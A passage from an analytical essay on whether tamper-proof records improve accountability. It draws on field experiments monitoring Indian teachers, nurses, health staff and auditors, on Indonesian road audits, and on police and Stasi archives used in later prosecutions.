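Citizens are also badly placed to spot unlawful conduct by a whole agency. Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit obtained around 2,000 full bank statements when the law allowed it only basic information about accounts, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. Because the unit used an official data channel, a record of its request might well have looked routine. The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews whether the state obeys the law, knew what the law permitted and made the case public. The unit then suspended the queries, the Ministry of Justice announced an audit, and three parliamentary committees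 planned a joint hearing, which is how Bovens describes a forum working.

### Bhutan's model for Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone is planning a second blockchain ID. In late 2025 it signed an agreement with Sign, a blockchain company (Biometric Update, *Sierra Leone partners to build blockchain-powered digital ID system*). Bhutan joined in 2026, and Bhutan's national digital identity system is to serve as the model (Biometric Update, *Sierra Leone partners with Bhutan, Sign on digital identity platform*). The plan covers open-source software, training for local engineers, and a working group to draw up a timetable.

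Bhutan's digital ID system, running since 2023, places credentials in an app on the holder's phone and the information needed to verify them on a public blockchain. A wallet on a citizen's own phone can keep a list of what she shared and with whom, so she has her own record and doesn't have to ask the operator for the log. But the wallet records only exchanges that pass through it, so it won't show when a clerk opens her file in a ministry's database.

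The best reason to copy Bhutan would be a case in which a citizen used the wallet's history to win a complaint against an official. The report of the agreement mentions no such case, though a partnership announcement is an unlikely place to find one. A phone wallet also suits Bhutan better than a country where many customers would need a thumbprint reader at the branch, as Kiva assumed they would.

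The promoters can reasonably say that Sierra Leone is building the missing institution at the same time. In April 2026 the cabinet approved the country's first data protection policy, with a single authority to oversee both personal data and access to public information (Bangura, 2026, *Cabinet Approves first ever Data Protection Policy*). The government says the new body will have stronger powers to investigate and enforce. If so, it could do for Sierra Leonean patients what the Inspectorate does for Estonian ones.

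Journalists and civil society groups object to the resulting bill, which went before Parliament in November 2026. They welcome data protection, but the bill would also repeal the 2013 law on access to information and remove the means of enforcing it, they argue in a statement reported in *Media, Civil Society Groups Urge Parliament to Reject Data Protection and Access* (Sesay, 2026). "The right survives on paper while the machinery for enforcing it is dismantled," they wrote. If they are right, a citizen who finds an unexplained check in her new wallet will be able to prove it happened, but may not be able to make the official explain it.

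## Does reliable recording change behaviour if nobody acts on it?

Estonia fines officials who pry into personal data, while Sierra Leone's first blockchain ID exposed nobody, but the countries differ in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little about what their records contributed. Field experiments avoid this problem. Researchers choose by lottery which schools, clinics or villages get a new way of recording or checking, then compare them with those not chosen. The experiments closest to the question took place in India and Indonesia between 2003 and 2012. Several concerned a simple fact, such as whether a nurse had turned up for work. In each experiment, the researchers gathered their own evidence, often through surprise visits, so they could measure what people did as well as what the records showed.

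### Cameras in village schools

Seva Mandir, a non-profit, runs about 150 one-teacher schools in villages around Udaipur, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. A school closes when its teacher is absent. In August 2003, researchers visited unannounced and found 44% of teachers absent. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, tested a remedy in 113 of the schools by giving 57 of them a camera. Each day a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of lessons. Heavy tape and a seal protected the date and time settings. A day counted if the two photos were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

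The photos then determined the teacher's pay, in rupees:

monthly pay = 500 + 50 × (days attended beyond the first 10)

A teacher who came on 20 days earned 1,000, one who came on 26 earned 1,300, and one who came on 10 or fewer earned 500. In the 56 comparison schools, teachers got a flat 1,000 and a reminder that Seva Mandir could dismiss them for repeated absence, though it dismissed nobody during the study.

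Over the next 30 months, teachers were absent an average of 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Almost a quarter of the teachers in the other schools were absent more than half the time, while none in the camera schools were. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, a modest gain. Seva Mandir kept the scheme going, and in a follow-up year ending in September 2007, teacher attendance was still 72% in the camera schools, against 61% elsewhere. The gap had roughly halved, mainly because attendance had fallen in the camera schools.

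Teachers had a reason to cheat, and the researchers could see how often they succeeded by comparing the photos with surprise visits. The two agreed on 80% of the 1,337 days that had both. On 4% of those days, the teacher was missing in the middle of a day that the photos showed as full, but nobody tampered with a camera's clock.

The teachers may have responded to the money, or to knowing that their employer now had a daily record. A third group of schools with cameras and ordinary pay would have separated these explanations, but Duflo and colleagues write that this was not feasible. Instead they used a feature of the pay formula. A teacher who has come on only 5 days by the 21st, with five working days left, can reach 10 at most, so he will earn 500 rupees whether or not he comes again that month. The camera still records him, but the record has no effect on his pay until the month ends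 and the count restarts. Teachers in this position became more likely to come to school as soon as the new month began, while those who had already passed 10 days did not.

The economists also fitted a model of a teacher's daily choices to the data from the camera schools. With the bonus set to zero, the model predicted attendance close to that of the comparison schools, so the money alone could account for the whole effect. This is weaker evidence than a third group would have given. The same jump would have appeared if teachers had believed that Seva Mandir would dismiss anyone who came on fewer than 10 days in a month. But Seva Mandir's head of education told the researchers that it judged teachers over a year or more, so I think the economists' reading is probably right.

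### Stamping machines for nurses

Seva Mandir next tried a similar scheme with government nurses in the same district. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) report in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* that it worked for six months and then stopped working. The nurses staffed subcentres, small rural posts for first aid, prenatal care and malaria treatment. A 2002–03 survey had found them closed 56% of the time.

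Seva Mandir put a time-and-date stamping machine in each of 49 subcentres and left 51 others as they were. The machine sat in a locked, password-protected case, and the nurse had to sign and stamp a register on the wall three times a day. In subcentres with one nurse, she did this only on Mondays, when the district had ordered all nurses to stay at their posts. In subcentres with two, the more junior nurse, who had a yearly contract, did it three days a week. Each month Seva Mandir totalled the absences and sent them to the health administration, which controlled the nurses' pay. The district's chief medical officer had announced that a nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days would lose pay for her absences, and would face suspension if it happened in a second month.

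Between May and October 2006, surprise visitors on Mondays found 59% of the monitored single nurses at work, against 30% of the unmonitored ones. Between November and June 2007, they found 43% of each group. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were less likely to be present than the unmonitored ones. The estimate of the early gap is imprecise, because the researchers made few visits and did not start checking the comparison subcentres until September. The evidence that the gap disappeared is stronger, because the effect also fell to zero among the nurses on yearly contracts.

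Anyone who read only the official register would have missed the decline. As the months passed, it showed fewer full days at work, more "exempt days", when the nurse was supposedly on other official duties, and more days with a "machine problem", but no increase in absences.

A nurse whose machine had broken did not have to stamp until a member of Seva Mandir's staff met her at the subcentre with a replacement, so she could put off stamping by staying away. Some of the machines "looked as if they had been hurled into a wall". Breaking a machine left a gap in the record that no check on the earlier stamps could have filled.

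A nurse needed the complicity of her supervisors at the local health centre to get an exempt day. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of official meetings had not risen. The growth in exempt days came from "surveys" and "immunization work" in the field, where nobody could confirm that the nurse had gone. Excuses that the district had explicitly ruled out also came back into use. The supervisors refused to give the researchers their own lists of exempt days.

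The economists think the health officials never wanted the scheme. The officials could hardly reject it, because it came from the head of the district, but they had to deal with the angry nurses. By granting exemptions, they obeyed the order on paper and gave the district head no grounds for disciplining anyone. Patients did not press the officials either. More than three quarters of visits to health providers in the area were already to private practitioners and traditional healers, and the number of patients at the subcentres did not rise even while the nurses were coming to work.

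### Fingerprints in Karnataka

An outside organisation had run the nurses' scheme, which left open whether a government would do better with its own system. Health officials in the southern state of Karnataka designed a fingerprint system and raised the money for it before any researcher was involved. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017, *The devil is in the details*) helped the state choose 140 of 322 primary health centres by lottery and followed them for about 15 months from mid-2011.

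Under the old system, a doctor who had been away for several days could sign the paper register for all of them on returning, and inspectors could not detect this unless they had seen the register in the meantime. Under the new system, staff scanned a thumb on arriving and leaving, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital, Bengaluru. This made it much harder to alter attendance records afterwards. The state planned to use the data to deduct unauthorised absences from each person's leave, which staff could otherwise save up and partly exchange for cash.

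A deduction had to pass through these steps:

1. The state compared the fingerprints with the approved exemptions and calculated how many days were missing.
2. It sent the staff member a "show cause" notice, which invited an explanation.
3. The sub-district health officer considered the reply and could deduct casual leave, which expires each year.
4. To deduct the more valuable earned leave, the officer had to send another written notice and wait for another reply.
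5. If the reply was unconvincing, the officer sent a request with reasons to a director in Bengaluru.
6. If the director agreed, the request went to the Accountant General's office, in a different department.

Sub-district officers never made a real effort to use this procedure, and they approved almost every exemption that doctors asked for. Only about half of the doctors in charge of the health centres had received the previous month's attendance report. In the last three months of the study, 7% of the doctors in centres with the machines had issued a show-cause notice to any of their staff, compared with 9% in centres without them. Three times, the head of the programme scolded the sub-district officers by video conference, and they apologised and promised to do better, but attendance did not change in the following days.

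In the terms used for the registrar's expected penalty, the machines raised the chance that evidence would survive, but the chance that someone would act on it stayed near zero. Attendance still rose modestly. Surprise visitors found 37% of medical staff at work in the comparison centres and 5.5 percentage points more in the centres with machines. Nearly all of the increase came from nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, whose attendance rose by about 7 points. The estimate for doctors, who were present only 31% of the time in the comparison centres, was 1.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The overall effect lasted about ten months, then shrank as the pilot wound down.

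This is the best evidence that reliable recording can change behaviour without any formal penalty. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that the nurses responded because they did not want their superiors to see them as delinquent. The share of visits at which at least one doctor or nurse was present did not rise, which implies that the nurses worked their extra hours mostly when the doctor was there too. If that explanation is right, the nurses did have a reader, the doctor who supervised them. Sub-district officers also told the researchers that they expected nurses to be present 23 or 24 days a month and doctors only 16, so a nurse had more to lose from a bad record. Staff may also have believed that the announced deductions would eventually come, in which case the effect would have faded as they learned otherwise. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

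The extra attendance seems to have done some good. In the areas with machines, mothers were 4.6 percentage points less likely to report a baby of low birth weight, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. But women there also paid more for deliveries and knew less about the state benefits they could claim. The researchers suspect that some staff charged patients more to make up for the inconvenience of being monitored. The fingerprint readers did not record what patients paid.

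The state also had a decent reason to be cautious about deducting leave. In 43% of the cases where surprise visitors found a staff member at work, that person had recorded no fingerprint all day. In a third of the checks, the device or its phone was out of order. Automatically docking leave for every missing print would have punished many people who had come to work.

Karnataka ended the programme, which saved taxpayers millions of dollars according to *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the evaluation. But in April 2022 the state's health minister ordered biometric attendance at more than 3,000 hospitals and offices, and from August 2024 staff had to record their attendance by mobile phone, according to HRKatha, a news site for personnel managers. Annapurna (2026), in *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial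 recognition attendance*, reported that in February 2026 the health department announced facial recognition for government doctors, with pay tied to verified hours, after complaints that some had marked their attendance and left. Each of these systems makes it harder to fake an entry. The February plan also revives the link to pay, which the state had planned in a weaker form in 2011 but never enforced.

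### Why similar devices had opposite effects

| | Teachers, Udaipur | Nurses, Udaipur | Health staff, Karnataka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Seva Mandir | Government | Government |
| Who could excuse an absence | Seva Mandir | The nurse's supervisors | The doctor for a few days a month, then the sub-district officer |
| Effect of an unexcused absence on pay or leave | Up to 50 rupees less pay per day | Pay cuts at first, then hardly any | None in practice |
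| Change in attendance | 21 points higher over 30 months | 28 points higher for six months, then nothing | 5.5 points higher for medical staff, nothing for doctors |

The devices do not explain the difference, since each produced a dated record that was hard to alter, and the nurses' stamping machine was no easier to fool than a camera. Contract type explains at most some of it. The teachers had short contracts and could not easily resist, while most government nurses had tenure. But the nurses on yearly contracts in Udaipur also stopped responding once their supervisors began to excuse them.

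Unlike the other two schemes, the teachers' scheme had a pay rule that took effect unless somebody intervened. In Udaipur, Seva Mandir worked out each teacher's pay from the photos, so teachers had to prove they had been at school to get the money. An absent teacher would have been paid less even if officials did nothing. In Karnataka, the state had to prove that a doctor had been absent and then persuade officials in several offices to care. When those officials did nothing, the doctor kept full leave.

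Seva Mandir also wanted its schools open and had nobody to appease. The health officials had to work with the people they were supposed to punish, and in Karnataka they had good reason to fear losing them. A fifth of the health centres had a vacant doctor's post at the start of the study, and private hospitals paid better. Even without penalties, nurses and doctors in the monitored centres were less satisfied with some aspects of their jobs, and fewer new nurses, technicians and pharmacists chose to work there. The attendance data can't show whether an official who let a doctor off was protecting a friend or thought a doctor who came twice a week was better than none.

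Seva Mandir's scheme had the same loophole that the nurses used. If a camera broke, the teacher got credit for the day. But teachers had to report the fault within 48 hours, and the organisation that replaced the camera also paid the wages, so it had a reason to replace it quickly.

### Who chooses the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, the regulator was willing to act but received bad data, whereas officials in Karnataka received good data and would not act on it. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who measured their smoke and waste water. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose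 their licences.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the audit reports were largely made up. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently did not take all the readings. Independent engineers measured the same chimneys and pipes soon afterwards and found that 29% of the auditors' readings had wrongly shown the plant to be within the legal limit. The reported figures clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

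With the regulator, the economists changed the arrangement for about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

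If the engineers choose each reading in their 20% sample independently, the chance that they repeat at least one of ten readings an auditor invented is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully when the factory was not their client, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and fell most at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear, since the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for readings far above the limit.

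This result is encouraging for people who want better records, because more truthful information can change the behaviour of those under scrutiny when somebody with power is willing to act on it. But the reform improved what the auditors wrote down, whereas putting the old reports in a hash chain would only have preserved their invented readings. The engineers made a second record of a fifth of the readings, and because nobody knew which fifth, their checks affected the rest too. The parts of the reform were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depended on each other, since a higher fee without surprise checks would only have given a dishonest auditor more money.

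### Auditors and neighbours

The officials in Udaipur had let nurses off partly because patients did not complain. Reformers often hope that citizens will watch more closely if given the chance, and an experiment in Indonesia compared monitoring by citizens with government audits. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that had each won a grant to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. The typical grant was about $8,800, more than the village government usually spent in a year.

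The villages already kept complete accounts. The team building a road had to list the price and quantity of every material and the wages for every kind of labour, and the total had to match the grant. To find out what the roads had actually cost, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each one to measure the rock and sand, asked suppliers about prices and interviewed villagers about wages. They also built four short roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. Since the accounts balanced, the theft was hidden by false entries, such as a truckload of gravel that never arrived or wages for people who had worked as volunteers.

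Olken varied audits and public participation by lottery. In 283 villages, the government's audit agency announced before construction that it would definitely audit the project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In about two thirds of the villages, chosen separately, his team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the builders had to account for the money. Half of these villages also got anonymous comment forms, and someone read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

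The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Most of that reduction came from officials expecting someone to read their records, because the final round of audits took place only after Olken's engineers had finished measuring. To make the threat believable, the agency had audited one village in each subdistrict during construction. The auditors seldom found proof that would have stood up in court, and prosecution was rare. But they read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, which could shame officials in front of their neighbours. Almost 20% of the money still went missing in the audited villages, and officials there gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, perhaps as a substitute for stealing.

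The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but on average they had little effect on missing money. They did reduce the amount missing from wages, but gravel, rock and sand made up most of the spending. A villager who had worked on the road knew what he had received and wanted the rest, whereas a missing load of gravel cost each villager only a little. The comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out, because village leaders tended to give them to their own supporters.

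In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages where people were not expecting a guaranteed audit, but no effect where they were. They argue that villagers who expect a credible official to check the project leave the job to that official. If so, Olken's small average effect combined villages where participation worked with villages where people had decided they didn't need to take part. They looked for this pattern after the experiment, in smaller subgroups, so I would trust it less than Olken's main result on audits.

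From 2003 Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how their mayors had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with ones that had not. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and legal action against those involved was 20% more likely. The effect was smaller than in Java, where the fall of eight percentage points was more than a quarter of the missing money, but it lasted after the auditors had left. The economists attribute most of the reduction in Brazil to greater fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties, and less of it to voters. In both countries the auditors produced new information that better care of the existing records would not have supplied.

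### When information leads to an answer

Two well-known arguments about transparency can be checked against these results. In *Social Accountability* (2015), the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguished tactical projects from strategic ones. A tactical project gives citizens information and assumes that they will organise and that officials will respond. A strategic project backs up citizens' voice with reforms that give the state the capacity to respond, which Fox calls "teeth". He argued that most of the disappointing results of transparency projects came from tactical ones.

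Olken's invitations were tactical in this sense, and his average result fits Fox's argument. So do the Udaipur nurses, since the scheme had teeth for six months and worked for about as long. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista's finding fits less well, because in Java voice did more where teeth were missing. Fox could reply that the audits in Java ran alongside the villagers' participation but made no use of it. An auditor who started with the comment forms and then looked for the missing gravel would be a better example of what he recommends, but the experiment didn't include one.

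Fox had made a finer distinction in a 2007 article, *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*. He argued that clear information about how an institution behaves may be enough to make it answer questions, but that sanctions take more than that. The Indian health experiments had unusually clear information, yet they suggest that even answers may not follow. After Karnataka's doctors had precise data on absence, they issued no more show-cause notices than before, although such a notice only demands an explanation. In Udaipur, the supervisors would not show the researchers their lists of exempt days.

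In *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* (2014), Stephen Kosack and Archon Fung reviewed 16 experiments on giving people information about public services. They concluded that information helps most easily where people can go elsewhere for the service, or where front-line staff and the officials above them both want to improve it. It is hardest for information to help where neither staff nor officials want to.

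This explains the teachers well, since the organisation above them wanted them in class. It also explains why Karnataka's doctors did not respond. Udaipur's nurses are harder to explain. Their patients could go elsewhere and mostly did, but this put no pressure on a nurse because she earned the same salary whether or not patients came. The officials above her were divided. The head of the district wanted her at work, but the health officers under the district head preferred to avoid trouble. A reformer who asked only whether "the government" supported the scheme would have been told yes, but the scheme needed the support of the people who approved the exemptions.

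### The comparison nobody made

None of these experiments tested immutability by itself. A test of that would give two groups equally detailed records, with the same readers and the same penalties, and let supervisors edit the records in only one group. The camera schools differed from the others in pay as well as in records. Karnataka came closer, because its fingerprint reader replaced a paper register that staff could fill in later, but the reader also sent data to the capital every day and arrived with a threat of deductions. In *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality*, Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons studied devices placed at random in tuberculosis clinics in four Indian states, but the devices also prompted staff to follow up patients who had missed a dose. In Java and Gujarat, the record-keeping technology did not change.

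Advocates of tamper-proof records can make a good argument from this gap. Teachers whose pay depended on photos had a strong motive to change the dates, and the tape and seal may be why none of them did. If Seva Mandir had tied pay to a paper register like Karnataka's, where people signed for days they had missed, the teachers would probably have signed for every day and the effect would have been much smaller. On this view, a record that is hard to alter does little by itself, but an employer can attach consequences to it that would not work with an editable one.

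I find this plausible, and an experiment with four conditions could test it. The record would be either editable or sealed, and either linked to pay or not. If the argument is right, sealing the record should change behaviour a good deal when pay depends on the record and very little otherwise.

The nurses, however, did not need to alter old stamps, because it was easier to break the machine or get an exemption. When a record is hard to change afterwards, people who want to cheat have more reason to influence what goes into it and the people who interpret it. This suggests that a sealed record linked to pay would still need someone to control the excuses, as Seva Mandir did.

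The recording experiments all looked for a change in how the monitored staff behaved, and the longest followed its schools for about four years. In Karnataka the official who introduced the fingerprint system left during the study, and a quick succession of replacements did not treat it as a priority. None of the experiments examined whether an intact record would be useful to someone who opened it years later, for example after a change of government.

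## Is a record worth keeping for a later reader?

An advocate of tamper-proof records can answer the sceptic by saying that we should count future readers rather than today's, because a country can change a great deal in ten years. Governments fall, and prosecutors take office who owe the old ministers nothing, as Albania hoped when it set up special anti-corruption prosecutors. Journalists obtain files, and witnesses who kept quiet out of fear find it safe to talk. Storage is cheap, and one capable reader in 2036 may be enough to convict an official for something done in 2026. Officials who expect this may behave better now.

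The developer offered the registrar a bribe of 5,000, and the registrar risked a penalty of 100,000 by taking it. Suppose nobody will read the title under the present government, but each year there is a 5% chance that a change of government brings in somebody who will, and the law allows ten years for a prosecution. The chance that a reader arrives in time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If 15% of such readers get the registrar punished, the expected penalty is about 6,000, and a registrar who cares only about money refuses the bribe. If the office also loses a tenth of its old records every year, the chance that a reader arrives while the evidence still exists falls to about 25% and the expected penalty to about 3,700, so the registrar accepts.

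With these invented figures, whether the record is preserved determines whether the registrar takes the money, even though nobody reads the record today. The result is fragile, because a registrar who gives half weight to a penalty several years away would take the money even with perfect records.

### The police archive in Guatemala City

On 5 July 2005, staff of Guatemala's human rights office entered a rat-infested munitions depot in the capital to follow up complaints about badly stored explosives. They found the files of the National Police, according to the National Security Archive's *From Silence to Memory* (2011). The state had disbanded the force after the 1996 peace accords ended a 36-year civil war. The authorities had previously denied that the archive existed, according to an Inter-American Court of Human Rights judgment published by the legal group CEJIL. Benetech, an American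 non-profit that supplied statisticians to examine the files, estimates in *Verdict in Guatemala Disappearance Case!* (2010) that the archive holds 31.7 million documents.

The files included the case of Edgar Fernando García, a 27-year-old student and union leader. Policemen seized him outside a market on 18 February 1984, and his family never saw him again. In October 2010 a court convicted two of the policemen. Three years later, a tribunal convicted the former director of the National Police, Héctor Bol de la Cruz, and a senior subordinate, and sentenced them to 40 years in prison. Kate Doyle, an analyst who testified at the second trial, described the evidence in *Guatemalan Court Convicts National Police Chief* (Doyle, 2013).

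Hundreds of police papers supported the charges. García's identification card had "kidnapped" and "subversive" written in its margins. On 24 June 1984, his family filed a habeas corpus request, which asks a court to make the authorities produce a prisoner. The next day, the police sent a reply signed by Bol de la Cruz, saying they had no record of García's capture. This false reply protected the police for two decades, but it became evidence of a cover-up once prosecutors could compare it with the other files.

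The prosecutors also had evidence from outside the police. The American embassy had reported the abduction to Washington within five days, in cables the Guatemalan police could not alter or destroy. The court heard a taped account by a friend whom the police had shot and captured alongside García, and who later escaped from hospital. A former police commander testified that men from military intelligence had taken García away that night. The army's archives might show what happened next, but *ONU insta a Guatemala a abrir archivos militares* (Peña, 2026) reports that United Nations experts were still urging Guatemala to open them in July 2026.

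### Torn paper in Berlin

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, knew that hostile people would read its files. In autumn 1989 its staff began to shred, pulp and burn them under orders meant to erase traces of unlawful acts, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*. From December, citizens occupied Stasi offices and gradually stopped the destruction. They saved most of what is now a 111-kilometre archive, along with some 16,000 bags of pages that the staff had torn by hand.

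Archivists have since pieced together 1.7 million pages from about 600 of the bags. At that pace the rest would take several centuries. A computer project that cost about €6.5 million reassembled only 91,000 pages before it stalled.

One rebuilt document helped convict a murderer. In March 1974 a Polish firefighter, Czesław Kukuczka, tried to force his way to the West with a dummy bomb. Stasi officers gave him an exit visa, led him to the border crossing at Friedrichstrasse station and shot him in the back. Investigators made no progress in the 1990s. In 2013 archivists reconstructed an order awarding medals to twelve officers for the operation, and it pointed to Martin Naumann as the gunman. *Aufarbeitungsbeauftragte Dr. Maria Nooke zum Urteil im Stasimord-Prozess* (2024), a statement by Brandenburg's commissioner for the legacy of the dictatorship, describes this as the decisive proof.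 German prosecutors charged Naumann only after Poland issued an arrest warrant in 2021. A Berlin court sentenced him to ten years in October 2024, when he was 80.

The 2024 verdict against a former Stasi officer for a 1974 border killing was unusual. During the 1990s prosecutors charged 251 people with crimes committed on behalf of the Stasi, and courts convicted 87, mostly with mild sentences, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-Stasi officer jailed over 1974 Berlin border killing* (2024). Far more people have used the archive outside the courts, with over 1.5 million gaining access to their files since 1992, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Stasi Records Archive*. Public bodies can also ask whether people in prominent posts collaborated, so a former informer may lose a job or a reputation without being prosecuted.

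### Yanukovych's folders

Ukraine's President Viktor Yanukovych fled to Russia in February 2014. Volunteer divers soon recovered 157 folders of papers from the reservoir beside his estate, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Reporters put the papers online, where they received 3.8 million views within days. The reporters eventually collected about 25,000 documents, many of them showing corruption on a huge scale.

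These readers had access, skill, motive and a new government, and they did not have to wait decades. Yet Hromadske's *One Year After Yanukovych Exposed, No Response From AG, Says Investigative Reporter* (2015) reported that a year later none of Yanukovych's associates had gone to prison for what the papers showed. Prosecutors did attach land deeds, company papers and financial statements to several criminal cases, according to the Kyiv Post. Courts have since convicted Yanukovych twice in his absence, neither time for corruption. The convictions were for treason in 2019 and for organising illegal border crossings and inciting desertion in 2025, according to NV's *Yanukovych accused of leading criminal organization to consolidate power*.

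### What hashes would have added

All these records were on ordinary paper, and they survived rats, mould, tearing and a reservoir without any cryptography. HRDAG's *The story of one document inside the AHPN* follows a police memo typed the day before García's abduction. Archivists found it crumpled, torn and mildewed but still legible, and it became evidence.

Hashes would have helped most with authenticity. Benetech's statisticians had drawn a random sample of the Guatemalan archive, and in 2010 one of them, Daniel Guzmán, used it to show the judges that the 667 papers about García matched many others in structure and content, and that nobody had picked them selectively. A hash chain dating from 1984 would have dispelled the suspicion of forgery faster, which would matter a good deal in a smaller case with no statisticians. It would not have shown whether the papers were picked selectively,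 and a prosecutor can mislead a court with a selection of genuine documents.

Defence lawyers often have other objections. Naumann's argued that there was no proof he had fired the shot, and a hash of the medal order would not have settled that. In Ukraine, a court refused to admit secret recordings as evidence against an earlier president, Leonid Kuchma. It wanted proof that Mykola Melnychenko, the officer who said he had made them, had followed legal procedure when he planted the recorders, according to Euromaidan Press' *Top 7 information leaks in the history of Ukrainian politics* (2016).

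A hash alone does little to protect against destruction. If the Stasi had anchored hashes of its files abroad and then burned the files, a reader today could tell that the files had existed and roughly when. That might justify some difficult questions, but the contents would be lost. The hash could not even confirm that a repaired page was authentic, because a scan of the glued paper would be a different file from the one that was hashed.

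Full copies in places the government cannot reach offer much better protection. The University of Texas hosts a digital version of the Guatemalan police archive. In May 2019 the interior minister, Enrique Degenhart, signalled that his ministry would take control of the originals and spoke of possible legal action against "foreign institutions" with copies, according to the National Security Archive (2019). After a public outcry and a court injunction, the government left the originals with the culture ministry. Georgia's Bitcoin anchors contain only hashes, so they could not replace lost records.

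### What can go wrong while the record waits

For most crimes, a later reader can use a record to prosecute only until the limitation period runs out. Naumann's lawyers also argued that the killing was at most manslaughter, for which that period had passed. Germany has no time limit for murder, so the case depended partly on which crime it was. Amnesties can also prevent prosecution. In a brief on a Guatemalan appeal, WCRO (2017), a war crimes research office at American University, argued that neither limitation periods nor the country's amnesties of 1986 and 1996 cover war crimes or crimes against humanity. A registrar who forged a title for a developer would not fall under such an exception, and could often be safe from prosecution well before a regime fell.

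Archives also need money every year. By November 2019 the staff of Guatemala's police archive had fallen from hundreds to 35, and the National Security Archive's *Guatemala Project Postings* list a 2025 report that calls the police archive "all but abandoned". A separate state archive holds testimony from victims of the war who applied for reparations. Its more than 57,000 files are deteriorating, according to ABC Color's *Guatemala y la ONU buscan salvar del deterioro el archivo de víctimas* (2026). *Guatemala races to save 60,000 case files of testimony about abuses* (Pérez, 2026) reports that archivists are trying to secure them before President Bernardo Arévalo's term ends in January 2028.

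Digital records need more upkeep than paper. Most offices can no longer read the floppy disks in the police archive, but anyone who knows Spanish can still read the mildewed memo. Vendors can also shut down their systems, as Kiva did with its identity protocol less than three years after launch. If a signing key leaks in 2035, a forger can use it to sign a document dated 2026. Signatures made with that key will then no longer show that a document is genuine, unless somebody anchored the genuine documents before the leak.

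Hash methods also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older method that many systems had relied on. A registrar able to do this could prepare two versions of a title, lodge their shared hash and decide years later which one to show. Archivists can avoid the problem by rehashing everything with a newer method before the old one fails, but only if the archive still employs somebody who knows to do this.

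### Officials who write less down

An official who fears a later reader can also stop creating evidence. The best test comes from a body with strong oversight, the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 its members agreed to publish transcripts of their meetings after five years. Most of them had not known that the transcripts still existed. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice dissent in meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that newer members conformed more but also that preparation improved, and concluded that the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

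So a reader five years away can change what officials do, partly for the better. But the Federal Reserve's members had to speak on the record to influence the decision, whereas a minister can avoid the record by giving an order by telephone. Evidence on such avoidance is thin because unwritten orders leave little for researchers to count. A British parliamentary committee that reviewed the Freedom of Information Act in 2012 could not conclude with certainty that the Act had made officials write less.

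The old files suggest that officials can leave out a lot even when they expect no outside reader. Stasi documents used "render harmless" for killing, and the Guatemalan police described a suspected subversive in their custody as "pending". Such files were still frank enough to convict people, probably because officials wrote them for colleagues. This complicates the case for keeping a record for a later reader, because a government that announces a permanent, tamper-proof record warns officials to be careful. The record may deter some of them but is likely to contain less evidence against the rest. Officials who start to expect an outside reader may also destroy any files they can still reach, as the Stasi did.

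The problem is smaller when an act cannot take effect without a record. A developer who steals land needs a title that a bank will accept, and a contractor who pockets money for a flood wall must first be paid. Officials can falsify the reasons for these transactions, but they can't leave the transactions off the books and still get what they want.

### When the later reader is an enemy

A record that nobody can destroy may end up serving a later government that is worse than the present one. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an efficient population register that recorded religion. After the German invasion, the occupiers used it to find Jews, and in March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry to destroy the cards.

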